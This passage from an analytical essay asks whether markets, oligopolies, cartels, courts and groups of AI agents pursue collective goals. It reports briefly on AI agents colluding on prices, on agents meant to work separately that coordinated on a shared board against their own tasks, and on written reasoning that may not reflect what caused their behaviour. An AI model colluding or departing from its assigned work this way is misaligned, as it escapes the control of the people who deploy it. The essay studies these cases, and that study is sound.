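Biology also supplies a candidate for the overall goal. Evolutionary theory gives biologists a reason to expect an organism's traits to serve its fitness, so they know what the fly's failure to make Y-bearing sperm works against. But Gardner and Grafen call the choice of what a group maximizes "largely arbitrary", and they pick reproductive success partly because earlier work on superorganisms used it. We have no theory that tells us what goal to expect the parts of a committee or a group of AI agents to serve, so we have to find a candidate and then show that the collective is directed at it. A lack of internal conflict is not enough to show this, as with the bakery that kept baking the same bread after its customers had left.

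## Does a market maximise anything?

We have no theory of which goal to expect from a committee or a group of AI agents. Economists have at least proposed candidates for markets, such as profit and welfare, and have proved theorems about when a market behaves as if it were pursuing one of them.

### An order without a ranking

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, argues that a market has no overall goal. He reserves the word "economy" for units such as a household, a farm or a firm, which divide limited means among competing ends according to one plan and one ranking of those ends. A market is a network of many such economies, and it "serves no such single order of ends". Hayek (1968) had already suggested calling this network a *catallaxy*, from a Greek verb meaning to exchange, so that people would stop thinking of it as having a plan.

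Two people can trade without agreeing on what the trade is for. A manufacturer may switch from magnesium to aluminium because aluminium has become relatively cheaper. This leaves more magnesium for other people, but the manufacturer doesn't need to know who they are or what they will do with it. Hayek does allow that people in a market share one purpose, to maintain an order that gives each of them a better chance of achieving their own ends. But this purpose is purely instrumental, and it belongs to the people rather than to the market.

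Hayek thinks it is circular to argue that prices rank people's ends. The argument is that if milk goes to whoever pays most for it, perhaps that person's use of the milk ranks highest. But a rich person may outbid a poor one for milk and give it to a cat, because what people can pay depends on their incomes, and their incomes depend on the market.

Hayek is right that a market can work without anyone giving it a ranking of ends. It may still behave as if it had a single ranking, just as a termite colony may behave as if it had a plan for its mound, though nobody gave it one. Economists have a precise way of checking whether a market does this.

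### Two rational consumers who are irrational together

Under the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a consumer who chooses one bundle of goods when they could afford a second does not choose the second when they could afford the first. Any textbook consumer satisfies this axiom, but the combined purchases of two such consumers may not.

Suppose Ann owns 35 loaves of bread and Ben owns 35 bottles of wine. Ann always wants three loaves with each bottle, and Ben always wants three bottles with each loaf.

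| Price of a bottle | Ann wants | Ben wants | Together they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loaves | 21 loaves, 7 bottles | 10 loaves, 30 bottles | 31 loaves, 37 bottles |
| ½ loaf | 30 loaves, 10 bottles | 7 loaves, 21 bottles | 37 loaves, 31 bottles |

Together they want more wine when wine is expensive, because the higher price makes Ben richer and Ben is the one who likes wine. At the higher price, their possessions are worth 105 loaves and the bundle in the bottom row would cost 99. At the lower price, their possessions are worth 52.5 loaves and the bundle in the top row would cost 49.5. So at each price they could afford the bundle they choose at the other price, which violates the weak axiom, although neither violates it alone.

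Ann and Ben's market is in equilibrium when a bottle costs one loaf. But if the price rises to two loaves, they want 37 bottles and only 35 exist. That shortage would normally push the price further from equilibrium, so this equilibrium lacks even the persistence of a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom when pushed.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that examples like this can be almost arbitrarily strange. Their theorems concern *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want beyond what they already own. If person i owns the bundle eᵢ and wants xᵢ(p) at prices p, total excess demand is

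z(p) = Σᵢ [xᵢ(p) − eᵢ]

When each consumer has well-behaved preferences, z has three properties. It is continuous in prices. Its total value, p·z(p), is zero because people spend exactly what they have. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price leaves it unchanged.

Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, set out Debreu's version of the result. For any function with these three properties in a market with J goods, there are J consumers whose total excess demand equals that function, except possibly at prices where some good is nearly free. Each consumer has continuous preferences, always prefers more to less, and prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one. So consumers' rationality alone puts no restriction on their total demand beyond those three properties.

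The exclusion of very low prices matters mathematically because the result does not extend in the obvious way to all positive prices (*Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number*, 2025). More importantly, the theorem shows that some population would produce any given pattern of demand, but actual populations may be better behaved. Toda and Walsh note that it does not cover assumptions about how preferences are related to possessions, or numerical limits on people's utility functions.

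*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) reports a proof by Kirman and Koch that total demand can take any form even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. Jean-Michel Grandmont, however, gave an example in which preferences are so spread out that total demand becomes regular and the market has a single stable equilibrium. His result requires each person only to stay within their budget. A market can therefore look either more or less rational than its members.

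### The representative consumer

W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 when total demand will look like the demand of one consumer however income is distributed. The condition is that an extra pound must lead to the same extra purchases whoever receives it, rich or poor. Person i's demand at income wᵢ then has the form

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p)wᵢ

where aᵢ may differ between people but b may not. Summing over everyone gives a total that depends on total income and not on who has it. Ann and Ben fail the condition, since when a bottle costs one loaf, Ann would spend three quarters of any extra income on bread and Ben only one quarter.

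This condition is so strict that Gorman's representative consumer "almost never exists", according to Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024). Jackson and Yariv also find, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, that the representative has the same kind of preferences as the people represented only under strong restrictions. Macroeconomists have nevertheless often assumed that consumers as a group behave like a single consumer.

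Kirman thinks this assumption "deserves a decent burial", partly because a representative who matches everyone's combined choices may stop matching them when something changes. For example, regulators might raise the deposit required to buy shares with borrowed money, which would affect only some investors. If the representative then no longer matched everyone's combined choices, one could construct a new one, but the old one would have given the wrong forecast.

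Another reason is that a representative consumer can match people's combined purchases perfectly and still rank situations differently from every one of them. Michael Jerison found a numerical example with two consumers who each have a fixed share of total income. Their combined purchases are those of a single rational consumer who prefers situation A to situation B, yet both of them prefer B. So even if a market behaves as if it wanted A, that may be no evidence that A is good for anyone in it.

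Kirman's objections count against using a representative to judge policies more than against the idea that a market can have a goal. A collective's goal can differ from its members' goals, and Jerison's example might be a case of this. The problem of change is more serious, because a goal should help predict what happens when something changes.

### A maximand that depends on who owns what

Markets do maximise something under fairly general conditions. In a competitive equilibrium, as Arrow and Debreu explain, suitable assumptions guarantee that nobody can become better off through a redistribution of goods without somebody else becoming worse off. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that such an equilibrium also maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities,

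λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

among all the ways of dividing up the available goods, provided that the utility functions are concave (roughly, that people value extra goods less as they get more).

To see why, suppose that an extra pound would give person i μᵢ units of utility. In equilibrium, each person buys a good until one more unit would add μᵢ times its price to their utility. If we weight each person's utility by λᵢ = 1/μᵢ, one more unit of a good adds its price to the weighted sum, whoever gets it. Moving a unit from one person to another therefore cannot increase the sum.

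Suppose Ann and Ben become more flexible. Ann's utility is now ¾ log(bread) + ¼ log(wine), and Ben's is ¼ log(bread) + ¾ log(wine). With utilities of this form, each person's weight equals their income. There are 40 loaves and 40 bottles.

| | Price of a bottle | Incomes, in loaves (Ann, Ben) | Weights (Ann : Ben) | Ann ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann owns the bread, Ben the wine | 1 loaf | 40, 40 | 1 : 1 | 30 loaves, 10 bottles |
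| The same, but half the bread is lost | ½ loaf | 20, 20 | 1 : 1 | 15 loaves, 10 bottles |
| No loss, but Ann also owns half the wine | ½ loaf | 50, 10 | 5 : 1 | 37.5 loaves, 25 bottles |

The original maximand still correctly predicts who gets what after half the bread is lost, but not after half the wine changes hands, even though that transfer leaves the total amounts of bread and wine unchanged. Nothing in the market works to restore the original weights. If the market has a goal, then a gift or an inheritance can replace it.

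The weights can also change without any transfer, because prices affect people's incomes. Toda and Walsh describe a result by Edmund Eisenberg and John Chipman in which the weights stay fixed. If each person owns a fixed share of every good, and people's spending patterns do not change as they get richer, then total demand at any prices maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, weighted by their shares. Ann and Ben's first market failed the weak axiom because their shares of income changed with prices. Ann had a third of their combined income when wine was expensive and two thirds when it was cheap.

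A stable maximand of this sort could be quite useful for prediction. In general, though, we have to find the equilibrium before we can calculate Negishi's weights, which brings the claim close to saying that the market wants whatever it does. The claim still has some content, since a market in which Ann and Ben fail to make a trade that would benefit both of them maximises no such sum. But the different maximands have in common only that no such trades are left over, which is much less than a single ranking of outcomes. The weights also don't measure how much the market "cares" about each person, since doubling the numbers we use for Ann's utility halves her weight and changes nothing else.

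### Could the traders agree on a goal?

If an outsider offers three loaves for four bottles, nobody in the first row of the table will accept, because the bottles are worth four loaves. In the last row they are worth two, so Ann will accept, even though the market holds the same goods in both cases. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares retells a conversation he had with John Wentworth, a fellow researcher in agent foundations. Wentworth makes the same point and concludes that markets are efficient but do not behave like single agents, because what they do depends on who owns what.

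Soares objects that a market could have consistent preferences over who gets which goods, even if it has none over the totals. Wentworth replies with two offers. One would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The other would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although accepting both would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off. Soares thinks sufficiently capable traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper.

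Wentworth later accepted this view in *Why Not Subagents?*, which describes two people choosing a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck. They could agree in advance that each will give up his veto with a certain probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Groups that keep making such agreements would end up with complete preferences, like a single agent's.

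The argument assumes that the traders have the same beliefs about which offers will come and that bargaining doesn't break down. In a market with millions of people, finding everyone who would have to sign could take more effort than the agreement is worth. Wentworth asks economists who deny that markets behave like single agents why they haven't got rich by arranging the missing contracts, and this difficulty would be an answer. A few AI agents that can easily make binding commitments might come much closer to behaving like a single agent. Even then, the weights in the resulting goal would depend on the bargain they struck, so one couldn't work out the goal from their separate preferences alone.

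### Two firms and a quantity that neither cares about

The results so far concern competitive markets, in which everyone takes prices as given. A competitive industry behaves as if it were maximising social welfare, and a monopolist maximises profit. *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade, 1994) works out when a few competing firms behave as if they were maximising a single "fictitious" objective.

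Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2, and the same holds for Firm 2 with q₁ and q₂ swapped. Both firms are therefore doing the best they can, given each other's output, only when each produces 4.

They produce exactly what a single agent would choose if it were maximising

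P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

Whenever only one firm changes its output, P changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in a 1996 paper. They called a function like P a *potential* and a game that has one a *potential game*.

P differs from both the firms' joint profit and total welfare. Joint profit is Q(12 − Q), which is highest when the firms produce 6 in total. Total welfare, if we measure it by what the product is worth to buyers, is 12Q − Q²/2, which is highest at a total of 12. The firms produce 8. P equals joint profit plus q₁q₂, and the extra term cancels the harm that each firm does to the other by producing more. For example, if both firms produce 3 and Firm 1 moves to 4, its own profit rises from 18 to 20 while Firm 2's falls from 18 to 15. P rises by 2, which is Firm 1's gain without Firm 2's loss subtracted.

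Monderer and Shapley asked what the firms in such a market were jointly trying to maximise, and wrote that they had no answer. The firms may have no joint aim, since each cares only about its own profit. P exists because their incentives happen to fit together mathematically, and a group can have a maximand like this without having a shared purpose. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) explains that players in a potential game can respond to incentives as though they had a common payoff, even when their interests conflict considerably.

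The firms also return to the maximum of P after a disturbance. If something pushes Firm 1's output up to 6, Firm 2 will cut its own to 3, after which Firm 1 will choose 4.5, Firm 2 will choose 3.75, and so on toward 4 each. Every step raises P. On Nagel's account, this counts in favour of saying that the pair has a goal. But with only two firms, treating the pair as maximising P predicts nothing that their separate pursuit of profit doesn't already explain. With thousands of firms, it might be much easier to find the maximum of one function than to track every firm.

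### Telling a cartel from a market

A *cartel* is a group of firms that agree to act together instead of competing. If the firms in the example formed one to maximise their joint profit, they would produce 6 in total instead of 8. An outsider could spot the difference straight away if they knew exactly how much buyers would pay, but outsiders seldom know this, and a high price might just mean that buyers want the product badly. Changing something for one firm and seeing how both respond helps an outsider tell whether the firms are competing or acting together.

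Suppose Firm 1 must now pay 3 for every unit it makes, perhaps because of a local tax, while Firm 2 still pays nothing.

| | Output before (Firm 1, Firm 2) | Output after (Firm 1, Firm 2) | Price before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing firms | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 4, 5 |
| One agent maximising joint profit | 6 in total, split in any way | 0, 6 | 6, 6 |
| One agent maximising total welfare | 12 in total, split in any way | 0, 12 | 0, 0 |

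Competing firms will both keep producing, because Firm 1 still earns 2 on each of its two units. But Firm 2 could make those units at no cost, so an agent maximising joint profit would close Firm 1 and make all 6 units at Firm 2. The joint profit would then be 36, compared with the 29 that the competing firms earn between them.

Maximising P minus Firm 1's new costs correctly predicts outputs of 2 and 5. So the test shows that the competitors don't maximise joint profit, which is what we need to know to tell them from a cartel, but it doesn't show that they maximise nothing.

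If Firm 1's cost rose to 6 or more, it would shut down even in competition, and Firm 2 would produce 6 in either case. We therefore could not learn how the firms decide from a shock that large.

Real cartels can also fail to maximise joint profit. Firm 1 may refuse to close unless Firm 2 shares the proceeds, and such payments could attract regulators' attention. If the firms can agree only on equal outputs, they would maximise their joint profit by producing 3 each before the cost increase and about 2.6 each after it. So a cartel is still possible if Firm 1 stays open. But Firm 2 would then reduce its output when Firm 1's costs rose, whereas a competitor would produce more. Someone who suspects AI agents of colluding on prices could test for this by changing one agent's costs and watching how the others respond.

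### When "the market wants" is true

Many statements about what a market wants don't claim that the market maximises anything. "The market wants more flats" usually means that, at current rents, people would like to rent more flats than landlords are offering. This is a claim about tenants and landlords, and it can be true or false. It may also support the prediction that rents will rise, although Ann and Ben's first market shows that a rising price need not bring demand back into line with supply.

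Statements of this kind sometimes do describe the market as a whole. Suppose we add more firms to the example, all without costs. Eleven firms will produce 11 units in total, and as the number of firms grows, the total approaches 12, the amount that maximises welfare. Three firms without costs are enough to drive out a firm with a unit cost of 3, because they push the price down to 3 by themselves. So it is fairly accurate to say that a competitive market "wants" the cheapest producers to supply the goods. Someone who believes this can correctly predict what will happen when one firm's costs rise, without knowing that firm's plans.

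The same person would be wrong to conclude from this that the market wants people to be well off. Welfare in this example is what buyers will pay, so if income moves from poor buyers to rich ones, the market will start producing different things for different people while remaining just as efficient. This is Hayek's circularity again. The market has something like a goal with respect to changes in costs, but not changes in who owns what, so a claim about what it wants is true only if limited to changes in costs.

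The claim that "the market wants growth" is much weaker. If a market had this goal, we would expect its members to make up for a fall in output. But a firm that sells less may lay off workers, who then buy less from other firms. Kirman regards unemployment as a coordination failure, and considers models with a single representative agent particularly unsuitable for studying it. Competition between firms does not give the market this goal either, because it favours whatever keeps a firm in business, whether or not the economy grows.

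By contrast, a cartel that closes its more expensive factory and shares the proceeds has profit as a goal in much the same sense as a single firm does. It can have this goal because its members have agreed on what to aim for and how to divide what they get.

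## Groups that represent goals and decide on them

On a stricter view than Nagel's, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and that representation helps cause what the system does. A cartel can meet this condition, because its members can write down what they have agreed to aim for and check their decisions against it. Two competing firms only behave as if they had the goal of maximising the quantity they jointly maximise, because neither knows or cares about it.

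### A goal inside the system

The biologist Ernst Mayr held a version of this view. He thought a process has a goal if an evolved program guides it to an end point, as instructions in a salmon's genes guide the fish to its home stream. The program exists before the journey starts, so the future doesn't have to cause what the salmon does now. Okasha doubts that a genome is much like a program, because whether a gene is active often depends on its surroundings, but, like Mayr, looks for the goal inside the system.

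In the simplest arrangement Okasha describes, the system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares it with current conditions, and then changes those conditions. A thermostat does roughly this. Its dial represents 20 degrees even if the boiler is too weak to heat the room that far, so the view allows for goals that a system never reaches. The view also excludes the marble, since nothing in the marble represents the bottom of the bowl.

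A tadpole reliably becomes a frog, but on the stricter view this is goal-directed only if the tadpole's genes represent the adult frog, and whether they do is controversial. For collectives, the view implies that a lake has no goals, and that a termite colony has the goal of building a mound only if something in the colony represents the mound.

### Two tests for rats and committees

A rat's goals can't be observed directly, so the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two behavioural tests, which Okasha describes. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then condition it to stop valuing the food. If it still presses the lever, it is acting out of habit. In the second, the experimenters change which action produces the food. A rat with a goal should be able to learn that the old action has stopped working and the new one works. Dickinson argues that rats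 pass both tests.

The tests also apply to the committee that cancels all travel to save money. Suppose the committee learns that it must return any money left at the end of the year, so savings are now worthless to it. If it keeps cancelling trips, it is probably following a routine. Or suppose the airline stops giving refunds, so cancelling a trip no longer saves anything. A committee whose goal is to save money should notice this and look for savings elsewhere.

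Several critics think the test with the changed action is too strict for animals. An animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn a new connection between cause and effect. Okasha agrees, and suggests a vaguer standard, under which behaviour is goal-directed if it is too flexible and complex to be feasibly explained without beliefs and desires. Finding out whether behaviour meets this standard usually takes experiments, since the Portia spider also looked as if it was planning its route.

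The tests have a different weakness when applied to a committee. The committee may stop cancelling trips only because each member, separately, no longer sees a reason to cancel them. The result would then show that someone on the committee represents the goal of saving money, but not that the committee does.

### What a group needs to be an agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions under which a group itself can have goals. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates them as conditions for any agent. An agent must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to satisfy its motivational states, guided by its representational states. A *group agent* is a collective that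 meets these conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a collective can meet them even if its members don't share beliefs or desires.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the conditions with a robot that stands bottles upright on a table. The robot scans the table for bottles lying on their sides and adjusts its grip to each one's size and position. It may misjudge a bottle in bad light or knock one onto the floor, but in normal conditions it has to form and act on its representations reliably. This requires some consistency, since a robot that registered the same bottle as both standing and lying down would have no basis for deciding whether to pick it up.

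People can share a goal without forming a group agent. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello's finding that when chimpanzees hunt monkeys together, each apparently wants the prey for itself, whereas human hunters can pursue it as a common goal. But for Pettit, even a common goal isn't enough to make a group an agent. Suppose several strangers on a beach see a child drowning and form a human chain to reach it. They all want to save the child, and they succeed only by acting together. But nothing about how the group works settles whether they would have used a life raft if there had been one, or whether they would have helped if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. One can only guess from what each person is like.

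A corporation differs because it has what Pettit calls "a plan for making plans". If its best-selling product fails, it can follow procedures to find out why and decide what to sell instead, and these procedures stay in place when staff change. So there is a somewhat vague fact about how the corporation would change its views and behaviour in circumstances it has never faced.

The bond market has no such procedures. Commentators sometimes say that it wants a government to borrow less. According to *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023), Pettit accepts that such talk is only a metaphor. Suppose traders sell a government's bonds because each fears losing money, and this makes borrowing more expensive. The government may then borrow less, but if it borrows more to cover the higher interest, nobody will ask on the market's behalf what went wrong and what to try next. The price of the bonds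 reflects traders' expectations about the government, so it is a little like a belief. The traders each have their own goals, but the network they form has nothing comparable that plays the part of a desire.

Pettit counts ant colonies and beehives as agents, but compares their members to the cells of a body because the insects contribute more or less mechanically. Human members must knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, even if they do so only to avoid starving. A group of AI agents could work either way. An agent that summarises whatever text it receives contributes much as a bee does, while one that knows the group's objective and the purpose of its own work is more like an employee.

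### The discursive dilemma

A group that decides by voting can be inconsistent even if all its members are consistent. Suppose three judges agree that a defendant must pay damages if and only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
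| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. If the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion that follows, the defendant must pay, although two of the three judges think otherwise. If it votes only on whether the defendant must pay, the defendant pays nothing, but the court has to deny that there was a contract which the defendant broke, although one majority believes there was a contract and another believes the defendant broke it.

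A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that for connected questions like these, no rule can do all of the following:

- give complete and consistent answers, whatever consistent views the members hold
- give every member's view equal weight
- decide each question by members' answers to that question alone, and in the same way for every question.

The judges' case shows why. They split two to one on each of the three questions. The court must give one answer to each question, and it must choose in the same way every time, so it must always side with the majority or always with the minority. If it sides with the majority, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant need not pay. If it sides with the minority, it holds that there was no contract and no breach, but that the defendant must pay. Both sets of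 answers contradict the rule that all three judges accept.

List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's attitudes cannot be a simple sum of its members' attitudes. They still think the group's attitudes depend on its members, since the group cannot change its mind unless something about a member changes. But the group's answer to a question can change without any member changing their own answer to it. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge B comes to doubt that there was a contract. The court now finds that there was none, so the defendant no longer has to pay, even though no judge has changed their opinion about whether the defendant must pay.

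The group can even accept a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose the plaintiff must also have suffered a loss to receive damages. If each judge thinks a different one of the three requirements is unmet, the court will find each requirement met by two votes to one and order a payment that no judge thinks is due.

### Are the members still in control?

Moen grants that majorities can be inconsistent but denies that this gives the group a mind of its own. If the court votes on the premises, Judge B can foresee the result and vote that there was no contract, contrary to what B believes, so that the defendant doesn't have to pay, which B thinks is right. Moen infers that if B votes honestly instead, B cares more about the court's view of the contract than about the payment. Whoever sets the agenda can also often get the verdict they prefer by choosing which questions the judges vote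 on. Moen cites a theorem that with three or more possible outcomes, any procedure that doesn't leave the decision to one person is open to such manipulation. Moen therefore thinks that individuals' preferences explain what a group decides, and that the group agent is at best a useful fiction.

In Moen's most troublesome case for List and Pettit, a group rejects something that every member knows to be true. Suppose all three judges know there was a contract, but B and C don't want the defendant to pay and don't know how the others will vote. To be safe, they both deny that there was a contract. The court's verdict is baffling if we treat the court as an agent trying to form true beliefs, but it is easy to understand once we consider what B and C wanted.

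The reply shows that members' strategies can matter a great deal, and that people who model a group as an agent may overlook them. It is less convincing as a general explanation. Moen holds that the outcome can be traced to individuals' preferences "whichever way it goes", but an explanation that fits every outcome is not very informative unless there is separate evidence of what those preferences are. B's trick also makes sense only because the court derives its verdict from its findings, so an explanation that begins with the judges still has to include how the court reaches decisions.

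Spiegel disputes the inference from inconsistent majority votes to a group mind. One could instead say that the judges have failed to form a common view, or relax the conditions on the voting rule. Spiegel also compares talk of group agents to thermodynamics, which describes a gas compactly even though its laws reduce to the statistics of particles.

Spiegel is right that the dilemma does not prove that groups have minds. A spreadsheet could collect the judges' votes on the premises and print the conclusion, and its output would differ from the majority's even though it has no goals. A board whose members agree about everything will never face the dilemma, but could still be a group agent. So the case for group agents has to rest on List and Pettit's three conditions. The dilemma shows that a group that meets them may have attitudes that most of its members do not share. The comparison with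 gases is weaker support for the sceptic, since a gas really does have a temperature, even though the motion of its particles determines it.

List argues that we should take group agents literally because economists and political scientists cannot make sense of firms and states without treating them as agents. This gives us a provisional reason to believe that they are agents, just as the success of physics gives us a reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Predicting what a group will do by treating it as a rational agent is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. List counts success at this as evidence that the group is an agent, not as what makes it one. Moen would answer that economists could do without the group agent if they knew more about the members. That is partly an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a small court and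 a large firm.

### From social to electronic hardware

List thinks of group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on "social" instead of electronic hardware, but notes that the people who design an AI system and switch it on are causes of what it does, while the members of a group are what the group is made of. A group of AI agents is created by people but made up of AI agents, so the discursive dilemma can arise among its members. For example, three AI reviewers might all accept that a correct and secure program should be released. They could then find by majority vote that a program is correct and that it is secure, yet vote against releasing it.

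Moen rejects the comparison between people in a group and neurons in a brain because people vote strategically and neurons do not. This reply applies to such a group only to the extent that its AI reviewers vote strategically, which they may or may not do. A reviewer's preferences about the outcome can explain the group's decision if the reviewer knows how the group combines the votes and cares about the release, but not if it only answers the question it is given, without regard to what the group will do with the answer.

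Much of List's paper concerns responsibility. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or somebody else has accepted liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that building AI that is a moral agent is too difficult technically, and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. More recently, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) argues that List and others concentrate too much on moral agency. A corporation can own property and be sued whether or not it is a moral agent, and Fourie thinks the law might one day treat an AI system similarly. Neither reply bears much on whether a collective has goals. Even a company that exists only on paper and pursues nothing can have legal standing, and a group of AI agents could pursue something without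 it.

Fourie also discusses an older objection that is more relevant. Manuel Velasquez argued that only individual people have real intentions, because only they have conscious minds, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If he is right, AI agents that are not conscious have no real intentions either, so his objection gives us no reason to attribute goals to the individual agents but not to their group.

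### Where a group of AI agents could keep its goal

*From AGI to ASI* suggests that group agents may emerge as AI systems specialise, because specialists have to coordinate. If the members communicate in writing, one might hope to find the group's goal just by searching their files.

A written goal guides a group of agents if a change to what it says would lead to a matching change in what the agents do. Suppose the agents that write, review and test code share a file that reads "Every test must pass". If somebody replaces the sentence with "Make the program faster" and the agents start working on speed, the file was guiding them. If no agent ever opens the file, it doesn't guide them. Even if the agents do read it, it may make no difference, because each agent's own instructions already tell it to get the tests to pass. A corrupted file might make all the agents crash, but that wouldn't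 show that the file had been guiding them, because the crash doesn't match anything the file says.

The shared list of failed tests guides the agents, but it records how things are, not how they should be, so in List's terms it is closer to a belief than a goal. The motivation comes from the agents' instructions, which cover only individual tests. Nothing in the group represents the outcome in which every test passes. On Nagel's account the group still has the goal of making every test pass, but on the stricter view it doesn't, unless many small goals can together represent a larger one.

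A coordinator's instructions are a clearer case of a represented goal. If one agent has the objective of getting every test to pass and assigns the others their work, its objective guides the whole group. But the goal may be only the coordinator's. Moen points out that when one person dictates what a group does, the group's attitudes are just that person's. We would have more reason to attribute the goal to the group if a new coordinator took over the same objective from the group's records, or if the other agents refused instructions that conflicted with it.

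A shared plan may specify what each agent should do today but not what happens if the plan fails. The agents would then be like the people on the beach. They come much closer to Pettit's corporation if they keep a record of their objective, what they have learned and what they will try next, and have a procedure for revising it. When a plan fails, they can write another that serves the same objective, and agents who join later can continue the work. The procedure also has to deal with contradictions in the record. If the three reviewers' findings all go into it, one agent might release the program because it is correct and secure, and another might withdraw it because of the vote against release.

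It matters how easily members can change the recorded objective itself. If any agent can rewrite it, it may show only what the last agent to edit it wanted. If nobody can change it, it can still guide the group, as a company's charter might, but the group doesn't decide on its own goals.

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, examines a real group of AI agents that had a shared record but no such procedure. Developers intended the agents to work separately, but the agents began using a common message board, where they assigned each other work and made commitments. Grinbaum distinguishes the board, which stored messages, from the collective order that the agents built by using it. Some agents treated what that order required as a reason to act, even when doing so hindered their own tasks. The evidence for this is partly the agents' written reasoning, which Grinbaum cautions may not accurately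 report what caused their behaviour.

Grinbaum thinks this collective does not qualify as a corporate agent, partly because it had changing members, unclear boundaries and no unified way of making decisions. On Pettit's account, the last of these is the most serious. An agent can obey what it reads on a board, and even make a sacrifice to do so, although the group has never decided what it is trying to achieve.

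## Testing for a collective goal by prediction and intervention

A group's records may not show what it is trying to achieve. Another approach is to set the records aside and test whether treating the group as one agent with a goal helps predict what it does.

### The intentional stance and the empty goal

Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting behaviour. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics, for example to predict where a falling stone will land. The *design stance* assumes that a thing works as designed, which is an easier way to predict when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* predicts that a thing will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, whatever it is like inside.

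*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses some of Dennett's examples to show when it helps to explain a system's behaviour by its goals. Physics explains a falling stone better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than the long list of apparently arbitrary numbers that part of the program uses to pick moves. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns on the heating when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple.

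We can describe anything as pursuing some goal. Even a brick maximises a constant utility function. We could wait to see what a system does, then write a utility function that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to any other. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. So anyone who uses the intentional stance needs a way to distinguish goals that help predict behaviour from goals that would fit any behaviour.

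### Earlier tests for single systems

Orseau and colleagues make two kinds of explanation compete. One treats the system as a *device*, which reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, and the other treats it as an agent with a goal. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under a goal explanation, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is the same average for the device explanations. A constant utility function is compatible with any behaviour, but this doesn't make it a better explanation, because an agent with that function would choose at random in this model and any particular behaviour would have a low probability.

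One test of the method used a triangle moving around a simulated maze with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to the square ahead and their own last move. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation fit much better. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, it looked like an agent only if the model allowed its goal to change. So the result depends on which goals the observer has thought of, and a group of AI agents with a goal that nobody listed could look like a device.

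Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this method considers only what a system actually does. Suppose a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The hypothesis that it is trying to stop the water fits perfectly, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that charges the most profitable price, by contrast, would probably change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. Dickinson's test of whether a rat notices that a new action produces the food relies on the same idea.

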